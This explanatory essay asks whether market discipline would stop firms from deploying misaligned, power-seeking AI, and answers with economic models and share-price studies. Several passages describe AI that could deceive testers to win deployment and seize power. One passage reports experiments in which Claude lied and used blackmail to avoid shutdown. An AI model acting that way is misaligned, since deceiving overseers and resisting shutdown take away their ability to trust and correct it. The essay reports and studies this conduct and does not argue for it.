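# Why markets punish harm to customers more than harm to outsiders, and what this means for AI

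## The claim that unsafe AI would not sell

Market discipline is the loss a firm suffers when customers, investors, lenders, suppliers or employees change their dealings with it. For example, a restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning soon loses business, even if no health inspector visits. Fines and court damages are not part of market discipline, since a firm can owe them without losing any customers. Firms that hurt their own customers usually lose business, while firms that hurt strangers, the public or future generations often lose little until a court or regulator acts.

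That difference bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers worry that companies will release misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. They worry most about power-seeking systems, which would gain or keep influence over people or resources in unintended ways because doing so serves the systems' goals. At worst, this would cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. A natural reply is that such a system would be a bad product. No sensible company would pay for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that lies to its owner or steals from them, and a developer that sold one would suffer once customers found out. The argument concludes that nobody would buy or deploy such a system, even if no one in the business cared about humanity.

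Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a brief version of this claim in a 2023 Twitter exchange, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*. LeCun wrote that the worst that can happen is that researchers find no good way to make AI systems safe and "we won't deploy them". A commenter under the post replied that the real disagreement is about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would then stop.

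The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a much fuller defense in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect market forces, supported by regulation, to keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They argue that organizations hand over important decisions only after a machine has done well at unimportant ones, so a system like that would never get near real power. They also cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise. This is not clean evidence for market forces, because by their own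 account a big part of why Cruise fell behind was that it lost its license, which was a regulator's decision.

AI companies make the commercial version of the argument about themselves. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), a profile of the company that makes the Claude models, has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". In it, a Salesforce manager says that customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (2025) that no business had ever asked her for a less safe product, and compared this to asking a carmaker for more crashes. Fortune (2026) described the same pitch to corporate buyers the following August. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, though its sales are real. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's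 business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers care whether the model makes things up and whether it does what they asked. Buyers encounter these faults in their own work and bear the consequences.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith states this objection well, though he thinks it fails. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would not fly, so there would not be constant crashes. He gives a similar example about house-cleaning robots, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. If developers could not work out how to give these robots the right objectives, we should expect firms to have a hard time making a profitable one, rather than lots of robots killing people's cats.

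He also argues that a kind of misalignment can make a product worse. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, seemed to hold a good deal of medical knowledge that users struggled to get out of it, partly because OpenAI had trained it to predict text and not to be helpful. Failures after launch are also expensive. He puts the direct cost to Boeing of the two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, at about $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. And a bad enough AI failure would kill the people who decided to launch the system, along with their families, which should make them more careful.

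### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and covers the years up to 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, business strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model with reasonable accuracy how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still at least superficially attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Sixth, that outcome is an existential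 catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021, and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

Critics have challenged nearly every step of the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists doubts about whether such systems are feasible, what disempowerment would amount to, and whether a future without humans would be a catastrophe. He then adds his own challenge to the idea that agents with many different goals would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it. The bad-product objection differs from all of these because someone who makes it can grant that dangerous systems are possible, and even easier to build than safe ones, and still hold that nobody would use them. It is best aimed at the second premise, and then at the end of the third, which says the systems would be superficially attractive.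 If they were not attractive, the fourth premise would have nothing to apply to, because it concerns only systems that somebody has deployed.

Carlsmith's second premise can hold even if nobody wants the dangerous feature. Suppose people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. Then, in his usage, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones. He thinks something similar holds for the ability to plan and for an understanding of how power works. Both are useful for running a company or a research program, and it may be hard to build very capable systems without them. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, likewise sees a "huge commercial incentive" to build machines that can plan and achieve goals over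 more and more complex tasks. Carlsmith is not certain that planning will be so useful. Plenty of tasks, such as translation, do not seem to need it, and he would find it very reassuring if planners turned out not to be especially useful.

On this reading Amodei's remark settles less than it seems to. Nobody ever asked a furniture store for a more flammable table.

### Useful enough to buy, dangerous in ways the buyer misses

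Carlsmith accepts much of the objection. He does not expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that plainly misbehaves, because a system that cannot follow instructions with common sense is not very useful, and even reckless firms test their products before launch. He worries about systems that pass those tests but have the wrong objectives. Such a system would be capable enough to behave well whenever doing so serves its goals, and that good behavior would make it attractive to deploy. He suspects that this kind of system will be much easier to build than one whose objectives are safe as well as its behavior.

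A buyer might not notice that an AI system is unsafe, for two reasons. The first is that tests cover a limited range of situations. Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point where a system leaves testing and gains influence in the world, even if only through people who follow its advice. After deployment, the system will meet situations that no tester thought of, perhaps with knowledge and abilities it has picked up since testing. The second reason is that an AI system, unlike a plane, may try to look safer than it is. If it has goals that reach beyond the test, it has a motive to pass, since deployment gives it more room to pursue them.

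The paperclip robot example helps little with deception, because the robot fails in front of its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this difficulty and discuss deception separately. They regard it as an important engineering problem, which developers already test for and which better AI will also help to detect. They may be right, but that is a claim about detection methods. Market discipline cannot replace those methods, because customers can punish only what they, or somebody they listen to, have found out.

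Anthropic's sales provide a little evidence that buyers react to the faults they run into themselves. In the WIRED interview, Steven Levy reminded Amodei that Anthropic's own experiments had caught Claude lying and, in one invented scenario, using blackmail to avoid a shutdown. That same week, Kahn reported that the number of customers on pace to spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic had grown sevenfold in twelve months. The evidence is weak because the behavior appeared in tests and not in customers' own work, and some buyers may have liked the company's openness about it.

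Other buyers suspect that an AI is unsafe and use it anyway. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who supplies the right food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more of both. He thinks the pressure to use them would be very strong during a pandemic, and that people who held back would lose out to people who did not.

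Carlsmith splits a deployment decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they count. A line of algebra (not his) makes the split easier to see. Let *p* be the probability they give to the system being misaligned, *B* the benefit to them if it is aligned, *b* the benefit they would still collect for a while if it is not, and *c* the cost to them when it goes wrong. If not deploying is worth zero, they deploy when

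(1 − *p*)*B* + *p*(*b* − *c*) > 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* = 100, *b* = 60 and *c* = 1,000. Deployment then looks worthwhile if the firm estimates *p* at below about 10%, and it might well make that estimate wrongly if the system has passed every test. The firm also counts in *c* only the costs that reach it. If four-fifths of the damage falls on other people, *c* drops to 200, and the same firm would deploy at any *p* up to about 42%. The market therefore keeps a dangerous system out of use only if the firm is roughly right about *p* and *c* includes most of the damage.

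### Who bears the harm, and when it shows

How far those two conditions hold varies greatly between products, and two terms help sort the cases. A counterparty is anyone who deals with a firm by choice and can change the terms or leave. A restaurant's counterparties include the diner, the cook, the fish supplier and the bank that lent the money for the ovens. An outsider, or "third party" to economists, is someone the firm harms without dealing with them, such as the upstairs tenant who breathes the fumes from the fryer. People not yet born can also be outsiders. The tenant can't punish the restaurant by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never a customer.

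The fumes are an externality, which is a harm that an activity does to people other than those who decide on it and that its price does not include. The diner's bill covers the fish, the rent and the wages, but includes nothing for the tenant who has to keep the windows shut in July.

Even people who could walk away find some harms hard to punish. Latent harm appears long after the act that caused it. A tanning salon customer leaves looking well, and any skin cancer appears decades later, when the salon may no longer exist. Diffuse harm is spread so thinly across many people that no victim has much reason to act or can easily prove the cause. An automated sales call that wastes ten seconds for each of ten million people takes more than three years of their time in total, but hardly anyone will do more than hang up.

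Two of these distinctions, who bears the harm and how soon it shows, give a rough grid:

| | Harm shows soon | Harm shows late |
|---|---|---|
| **Falls on the buyer** | A house-cleaning robot that kills the cat | Asbestos insulation, for those who install it or live with it |
| **Falls on outsiders** | A leaf blower that wakes the whole street | Leaded gasoline |

The objection is strongest in the top left cell, where the harm falls on the customer and is easy to see. The robot's owner finds the cat, knows which machine did it, returns the robot and tells everyone. Airliner crashes and chatbots that make things up in front of a paying client belong in the same cell. Asbestos buyers could have refused the product, but for a long time they could not see the harm. Everybody on the street notices a leaf blower within seconds, but sales do not suffer because the person who pays for it is the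 one who wanted the leaves gone. The neighbors will need a town ordinance to stop it. People who breathed the exhaust of leaded gasoline had no purchase to withhold, and for decades they could not point to an injury.

Some products fall into more than one cell. The people social media may harm include its own users, many of whom suspect this but keep using it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with transportation. After a crash, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to the vehicle, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a social media feed is so hard to trace that researchers still argue about it, and market forces arguably failed there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to be more like transportation and others more like social media.

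So the objection can be right about house-cleaning robots without settling the case of power-seeking AI. That case depends on whom such a system would harm first, and whether anyone able to refuse it would learn of the harm in time.

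## How customers punish a seller, and why outsiders cannot

Suppose a company sells a space heater with a cheap thermostat that sometimes sticks, so the heater scorches the carpet. Six things have to happen before customers can punish the company for this, and each might not happen.

1. The harm occurs. A dangerous product can go a long time without hurting anyone. A chemical plant with a 1% chance of exploding each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and for those ten years its record looks just like a safe plant's.
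2. Someone notices. Nobody misses a scorched carpet, but a heater that gave off traces of something carcinogenic could go on selling for decades.
3. Someone traces the harm to the seller. If the whole house burns down, the heater burns with it, and the investigator may blame the wiring.
4. The injured party has somewhere else to go. Customers are stuck if one company makes all the heaters, or if every brand uses the same thermostat.
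5. The seller loses income. Most people buy a heater once in many years, so one angry customer costs the company little unless they warn other people.
6. The seller foresees all this when it chooses the thermostat. It won't if its engineers never mention the problem, or if the manager in charge expects to have another job by the time the complaints come in.

The second and third steps often depend on the courts. Lawsuits and investigations reveal what top managers knew about a problem, when they knew it and whether they could have stopped it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a corporate law blog at Columbia, points out that customers and business partners then use this information to judge the firm. So some of the punishment that appears to come from the market alone depends on information uncovered by the legal system.

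If the heater sets fire to the apartment next door, the neighbor notices at once and may well find out the brand. But the neighbor cannot take the fourth step because, like the tenant above the restaurant, they were never a customer. They can still warn people who do buy heaters, and those people will listen, since a heater that burns down the neighbor's apartment will probably burn down its owner's first. Outsiders often get some protection this way because customers look after themselves, but they get none when the product harms only outsiders.

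### How a price premium makes honesty pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much future business a firm must stand to lose before honesty is more profitable than cheating. They assume that no court will enforce a promise about quality and that managers care only about money. In their model, buyers cannot tell a good product from a barely acceptable one until they have used it, but they know who made it and freely share what they learn with other buyers. A firm that cheats one buyer therefore loses every buyer of high-quality goods in the next period.

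Even under these generous assumptions, cheating can be profitable. Competition pushes the price down to what the good costs to make, so an honest firm makes no profit and has none to lose later by cheating. A firm that cheats can sell poor goods at the price of good ones for one period. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality, so no firm supplies anything better.

The solution is for buyers to pay more than the good costs to make. Let *h* be the profit per period that an honest firm earns from this premium, *k* the profit from a single period of cheating, and *r* the interest rate per period. An honest firm collects *h* forever, which is worth *h*/*r* today. A cheat collects *k* once, at the end of the period, which is worth *k*/(1 + *r*) today. Honesty pays when the first amount is larger, which means when

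*k*/*h* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 10% a year, the right-hand side is 11, so a firm that makes $2 million a year honestly will stay honest unless it could make more than $22 million from one year of cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what the firm promised them.

The premium should attract rivals, but they can't compete it away by cutting prices, because buyers would take a low price to mean that the seller will cheat. Instead, firms spend the premium on things that become worthless if the firm loses its good name, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats.

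The threat is weaker when buyers forget, when new buyers haven't heard the news, or when a long time passes between purchases. It is also weaker when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad unit, since the whole industry then loses sales. If everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium is large enough to prevent cheating. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat, and buyers will pay only for minimum quality. The firm therefore has no future premium to lose in the second-to-last period, so it will cheat then too, and so on back to the first period. If buyers know only that the firm will close someday, the premium can still work.

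A heater company's neighbors pay it no premium, so they have none to take away.

### When it pays to skip a safety measure

The same kind of comparison works for safety, once it allows for legal penalties, for delay and for the chance that nobody ever finds out. A firm that cares only about money skips a safety measure when

*S* > *p*(*R* + *F*) / (1 + *i*)^*T*.

Here *S* is what the firm saves by skipping the measure, and *p* is the chance of being caught. (In the earlier formula about deploying AI, *p* was the probability that the system is misaligned.) *R* is the value of the business the firm would lose, *F* is the legal cost, *i* is the annual interest rate and *T* is the number of years before the firm pays. The right-hand side is the deterrent value, which is what the firm would lose if caught, weighted by the chance of being caught and discounted for delay. Klein and Leffler's model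 is roughly the case in which *p* is 1, *F* is zero and *T* is the time until the next purchase.

Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and the interest rate is 10%. In both cases below, the firm would lose $100 million if someone caught it.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being caught (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Business lost (*R*) | $100 million | 0 |
| Legal cost (*F*) | 0 | $100 million |
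| Delay (*T*) | 1 year | 20 years |
| Deterrent value | about $82 million | about $4.5 million |
| Decision | Takes care | Skips the measure |

Delay weakens the deterrent most. If the outsiders' case reached court after one year, its deterrent value would be about $27 million, just short of the cost of the measure. If the firm had a 90% chance of being caught but still paid only after 20 years, the value would be about $13 million. With *p* at 0.3 and a 20-year wait, the legal cost would have to be about $673 million to make the firm take care.

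These numbers are invented, and 10% is a high discount rate over 20 years. At 3%, the deterrent value in the outsiders' case rises to about $17 million, which is still too little. The most questionable assumption is that *R* is zero. Outsiders can't take their business elsewhere, but they might be able to pay the firm to stop, or customers might leave on their behalf.

### Pigou's gap and Coase's bargain

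Economists usually trace the study of externalities to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The private cost of an activity falls on the people who decide on it. The social cost also includes externalities, which are costs to other people, such as the dirty laundry and coughs of a factory's neighbors. When the social cost exceeds the private cost, the factory will produce too much smoke. Economists who followed Pigou suggested making the owner liable for the damage, taxing the factory an amount equal to the damage, or keeping factories out of residential districts.

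In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase objected that these remedies often make things worse, because protecting the neighbors also harms the factory. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the same outcome whichever side the law favored.

Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six. Crops are worth $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays that $3. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he forgoes that money by keeping a third. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him. The law therefore affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

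The farmer is an outsider, but he can withhold his payment. Coase did not think bargains like this were always possible; if they were, outsiders could protect themselves much as customers do. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, which can cost more than the bargain is worth. Although Coase thought economists overrated government regulation, he accepted that it might do better than bargaining where smoke affects "a vast number of people".

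Suppose that smoke does $50 of damage a year to each of 100,000 people, and that a filter would cost $2 million a year. The total damage is $5 million a year, so the filter would produce a net gain of $3 million. But if it costs $40 to reach an agreement with each resident, the negotiations cost $4 million and the deal falls through. Even if negotiating cost little, the deal might still fail, because residents would get clean air whether or not they contributed, and each would rather let the others pay.

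Bargaining also requires victims to know that something is hurting them. The farmer can count the trampled rows, but someone breathing an odorless gas doesn't know there is anything to bargain about. People who are not yet born cannot make an offer, so someone alive today would have to act for them and pay now to prevent later damage to others.

### Victims who cannot protect themselves by not buying

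Having customers among the victims makes a firm careful only if buying the product changes the buyer's own risk. Refusing to buy the faulty heater protects a customer's carpet, but a driver who refuses to buy leaded gasoline still breathes the lead from everyone else's cars.

Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) model this in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*. Each purchase does harm *Z*, which all *n* people in the population share equally. A selfish buyer counts only her own share, *Z*/*n*, so she buys whenever the product is worth more to her than its price plus that tiny amount.

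Suppose a tank of leaded fuel does $10 of harm, spread evenly over 10 million drivers, and unleaded fuel costs $1 more per tank. A driver who switches pays $1 more and spares herself a ten-thousandth of a cent of harm, so nobody switches. Each time all 10 million fill up with leaded fuel, each of them suffers $10 of harm. They would each be $9 better off if they all switched.

In a case like this, *R* can be close to zero even though every customer is a victim. A company that turns down an AI system for fear that it might one day seize power is in much the same position as the driver, because refusing the system does not protect the company from the copies that others buy.

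A tax equal to the harm would solve the drivers' problem, since leaded fuel would then cost $10 more per tank.

### Whether customers care about strangers

Many people care about harm to others, and Fosgerau and Weibull mainly study buyers who do. They give each consumer a degree of morality, *κ*, between 0 and 1. She considers what would happen if a share *κ* of all other people followed the same rule as she does. In a large population, she then counts about *κ* times the total harm, however many people share it. With *κ* at 0.25, the $10 of harm from a tank of leaded fuel counts as $2.50 in her decision, so she is willing to pay the extra dollar. Even a modest degree of morality could change what buyers choose, so it matters how much they actually show.

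*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) tested this with real money in a laboratory in Zurich. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and ran for 24 rounds. A product was worth 50 points to its buyer. Sellers could make a harmful version, which cost nothing to produce but took 60 points from a bystander, or a harmless version, which cost 10 points to produce. If everyone were selfish, buyers would choose only the harmful version.

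About 44% of purchases were of the harmless product, and the share stayed fairly steady after the first few rounds. Buyers paid 2.7 points more for it in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six, so by the end buyers and sellers were splitting the extra cost about equally. Adding two more sellers did not reduce the harmless product's share. It was 54% in those markets, though the difference was not statistically significant.

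This is real evidence against pure selfishness. But more than half of purchases still took 60 points from a stranger, when the harmless product cost on average less than 5 points more. (Some buyers who came late in a round may have had no harmless product left to choose.)

Caring was also unusually easy in the laboratory, because each purchase clearly determined one person's entire loss. In another version, buyers had to ask which products were harmful. They asked 73% of the time when the answer was free and 42% when it cost one point. Most of those who didn't ask bought the harmful product, although the harmless product's overall share fell only to about 40%.

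An extended version of the study by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2013; journal article 2015) compared Switzerland with China. Outside markets, people in the two countries showed similar concern for others, but harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets. In a similar laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases.

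Talking about the market can greatly increase the share of trade that goes to harmless products. In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (2022), Bartling, Valero and colleagues ran 187 markets with 2,457 participants, some of whom had an eight-minute online chat about the market. In Switzerland, the chat raised the harmless product's share from about 50% to nearly 100%. In China, the share rose by about as many percentage points, to nearly half, according to an interview with Bartling published by the University of Zurich. The effect was similar when the victims were left out of the chat, and when the harm fell on a tree-planting charity instead of someone in the room.

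However, when participants could skip the chat or leave early, as real shoppers always can, the harmless share was no higher than with no chat, even though most took part.

### What happens in real shops

*How Do Consumers Use Firm Disclosure?* reports a randomized field experiment in which households said they were more likely to buy from a firm after reading good news about its social or environmental record. The effects on what they then bought were small and short-lived.

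In *Consumer Responses to the Revelation of Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Christensen, De George and colleagues (2023) studied weekly US sales by brand after bad news. Sales did not change after the great majority of revelations. After a small number of highly visible ones, sales fell by 5.8% over the next four weeks. A brand that sells $2 billion a year would lose about $9 million of sales in those four weeks, and less than that in profit. If sales then recovered, avoiding that loss would not justify the $30 million safety measure.

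*Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (Meier, Servaes and colleagues, 2026) finds a stronger response. It compares similar products on sale in the same US counties between 2008 and 2019, using ratings of each firm's environmental and social conduct. A rating one standard deviation higher went with 10.6% higher sales the next year, or 5.8% if the standard deviation covers only changes within a firm over time. Sales also fell after bad environmental or social news but not before it, which makes it more likely that shoppers were reacting to the news.

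Meier and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ partly because theirs covers large US-listed firms, while the average firm in the Christensen study is small, private and foreign, and shoppers may not know which brands it owns. That seems plausible, and it fits the chain at the start of this section, since customers can punish only a seller they can identify. But the ratings mix harm to outsiders with other things. When Meier and colleagues separated them, the link with sales was statistically significant for diversity, employee relations and human rights, but not for the environment or the community. Employees deal with the firm by choice, so when customers reward it for treating employees well, that does little for outsiders such as people who live downwind of its factory.

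Customers who buy less of a good because it harms others may reduce the harm by less than they hoped. When one person buys less, the price falls slightly and other people buy a little more. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that even buyers who fully count the harm to others will still buy too much, because each correctly sees that giving up one unit reduces the total by less than one unit.

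Customers also disagree about what deserves punishment. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) uses payment card records to study 116 occasions when firms took a public position on a divisive social issue, such as reproductive rights. After the best-known of these, the customers most in favor spent 19% more at the firm over the following month, and those most opposed spent 12% less. Both effects faded but were still visible a year later. So customers move their money over matters unrelated to their own safety, and by enough for a firm to notice. On average, though, the firms gained revenue. A firm that upsets some of its customers may please more of the others, and neither group's spending necessarily reflects how much harm the firm does to outsiders.

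## What firms lose when they harm customers and when they harm outsiders

In the formula for skipping a safety measure, *R* was the value of the business a firm would lose if someone caught it. Economists estimate this loss from share prices. A share price reflects investors' expectations of a company's future earnings, so if customers are likely to leave, the price should fall when the news comes out, before sales fall.

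### Separating the fine from the lost business

An event study measures how far a share price moves on a piece of news, beyond what the whole market's movement explains. The researcher first looks at the months before the news to see how the share usually moves with the market. If the market's return on some day is *m*, the predicted return on the share is *α* + *βm*, where *β* is how strongly the share follows the market and *α* is its own average drift. The abnormal return is the share's actual return *s* minus that prediction:

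abnormal return = *s* − (*α* + *βm*).

Suppose a bank's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, and otherwise tend neither to rise nor to fall. A regulator announces that the bank sold customers unsuitable mortgages. That day the market falls 1% and the bank's shares fall 4%. The market accounts for 1.2 points of the fall, so the abnormal return is −2.8%. Because shares move for many reasons, a single case proves little, so researchers average over many cases.

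The fall includes money the bank will have to pay out as well as business it will lose. To get the reputational loss, researchers subtract the payments:

reputational loss = fall in the firm's value − fines − compensation − other direct costs.

This is hard to study in the United States because news of misconduct tends to come out over several years, starting with rumors of an investigation, followed by charges, a settlement and lawsuits from investors. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied Britain, where the news came out more cleanly. Between 2001 and early 2011, British financial regulators normally said nothing until they had finished a case, and then announced the offense and the penalty together. Lawsuits by investors were almost unknown there, so investors learned nearly everything on one day, including how much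 the firm would have to pay.

Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases and kept 40, dropping private individuals, unlisted companies and any case where the news had leaked or the amount of compensation was unclear. In 26 of the 40, the victims were customers or investors. In those cases, the firms' shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines averaged 0.13% of the firm's value and compensation another 0.18%. A bank worth £10 billion that matched these averages would have lost £262 million: £13 million for the fine, £18 million for compensation and £231 million in reputational loss.

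Estimating the reputation a firm loses over false accounts takes one more subtraction. If a company has exaggerated its profits, its shares were overpriced, and part of the fall only corrects the price. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) makes this correction for all 585 US enforcement actions over false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. For a firm worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, of which about $93 million would be the correction, $33 million the expected legal penalties, and $253 million the lost reputation.

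### When the victims are customers or investors

Research on these losses dates to the early 1980s, when Sam Peltzman studied false advertising. He then studied recalls of cars and drugs with Gregg Jarrell. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) reviews this work and reports that false advertising, recalls and fraud all led to reputational losses. In Karpoff and Lott's 1993 study of fraud, lost reputation made up more than 90% of the total penalty for cheating private parties, and courts and regulators imposed the rest. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that airlines lost value after crashes that were their own fault, but not after other crashes. We would expect this pattern if investors were considering whether passengers now had a reason to choose another airline.

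The losses from false accounts are the largest. Karpoff and colleagues estimate that the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the total legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per firm. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. The loss was greater for firms that depended more on implicit contracts, which are promises that no court would enforce. This fits Klein and Leffler's model, in which such a firm earns a premium for being trusted and loses it by cheating.

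These firms had deceived people who could respond immediately. An investor who no longer believes the accounts can sell the shares that afternoon, and a lender can ask for a higher interest rate on the next loan.

Boeing is a less clear example because airlines, not passengers, buy its planes. A 737 MAX 8 flown by Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. Boeing's market value fell by nearly $25 billion after the second crash, according to RepRisk's *Boeing* (2019). Passengers also affect Boeing's sales because they choose which airlines to fly. Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model* reported that little more than a week after the second crash, Garuda Indonesia said it was canceling an order for 49 MAX 8s, worth about $5 billion, because passengers were asking about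 the plane.

The $25 billion is the raw fall in Boeing's value, so it includes what investors expected Boeing to pay for repairs, compensation and grounded planes, as well as any reputational loss. Carlsmith puts those direct costs at about $20 billion. Investors could not have known that figure in March 2019, but it suggests that much of what they feared was direct costs rather than a loss of customers.

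Airlines also had few alternatives. In January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. On the first day of trading afterward, Boeing's shares fell by as much as 9%, and by early afternoon the company had lost over $9 billion in market value. Yet Bank of America's analysts told clients that Boeing would have some protection because only two companies in the world make planes of this kind, Fortune (2024) reported. An airline that has lost faith in Boeing has to wait for planes from Airbus, the other maker.

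### When the victims are outsiders

Pollution is the usual test case for harm to outsiders, because most of its victims are not the polluter's customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) measured how share prices react when firms break environmental laws. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when a newspaper first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when the first news was a formal charge.

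So pollution does cost shareholders money, and the fall is not much smaller than the 2.62% in the British cases, but here most of the loss comes from legal costs. Where the researchers had data, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and the bill for cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. After they allowed for such costs, lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, too little to distinguish statistically from zero. Share prices also fell further in cases that later brought a larger fine, but not in cases with a larger cleanup or a particular type of harm. Investors seem to have been estimating a penalty that would not have existed without a regulator or a court.

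Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study and got the same result with the original data. They found that share prices fell by less after more recent violations, again with no significant reputational loss on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the firms' value.

The other 14 British cases involved harm to outsiders. HSBC, for example, paid £100,000 for failing to report trades properly. Deutsche Bank paid about £6.4 million after it traded in shares of the truck maker Scania while running a sale of those shares. Its trades moved the price that other investors saw. Shares in these 14 firms rose by an average of 0.24%, which was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved that the offense was not against customers.

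| Study | Who was harmed | Sample | Average change in share price | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpoff and colleagues (2008) | Investors and lenders | 585 US cases of false accounts, 1978–2002 | −38% | About 25% of the firm's value |
| Armour and colleagues | Customers and investors | 26 UK cases, 2001–2011 | −2.62% | 2.31% of the firm's value |
| Armour and colleagues | Outsiders | 14 UK cases, 2001–2011 | +0.24% (not significant) | None found |
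| Karpoff and colleagues (2005) | Mostly outsiders | 478 US environmental violations, 1980–2000 | −1.69% on an allegation, −1.58% on a charge | About a fifth of the fall (not significant) |
| Brady and colleagues | Mostly outsiders | More recent US environmental violations | Smaller fall than in the 2005 study | Not significant |

The British study is best known for finding that reputational losses were "nearly nine times the size of fines". That figure compares the average loss across all 40 cases with the fine alone. If compensation is counted as part of the penalty, the ratio is about five. For the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, it is about seven and a half, and for the cases that harmed outsiders, there is no reputational loss to compare.

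In the British cases, regulators did not make up for the market's failure to punish harm to outsiders. Their fines were slightly higher for harming outsiders, at 0.19% of the firm's value against 0.13% for harming customers and investors. But firms often had to compensate customers and investors as well, and never outsiders, so firms that harmed outsiders paid less in total. *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU summary of the same research, argues that penalties for harming outsiders should be much larger. It adds that regulators seem to have recognized this since, and points to the far bigger penalties on banks for misconduct in the foreign exchange market and over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

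Foreign bribery is a useful comparison because it sometimes comes with false accounts and sometimes without. Most of the people a bribe harms, such as the public in the official's country, have no dealings with the firm. According to *Bribery Business as Usual*, share prices fell by 14.33% when the case also involved financial misconduct and by 6.05% when it did not. The return that investors demanded for holding the firm's shares rose by 3.52 percentage points in the first group and barely changed in the second. A 6% fall is still a serious loss, and more than firms lost over pollution, but foreign bribery alone did not seem to make investors trust a firm less with their own money.

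### What the subtraction can hide

Researchers can't observe a reputational loss directly, so they estimate it as the part of a firm's fall in value that remains after they subtract all other losses. Any error in the other figures therefore ends up in the estimate. For instance, a bank that has to stop selling a profitable but unsuitable product loses value even if every customer still trusts it. Armour and colleagues checked whether such lost profits explained their results by comparing offenses that had clearly raised profits with offenses that had not, such as careless handling of customers' data. The losses were about the same, which suggests that lost profits from the banned activity do not explain them.

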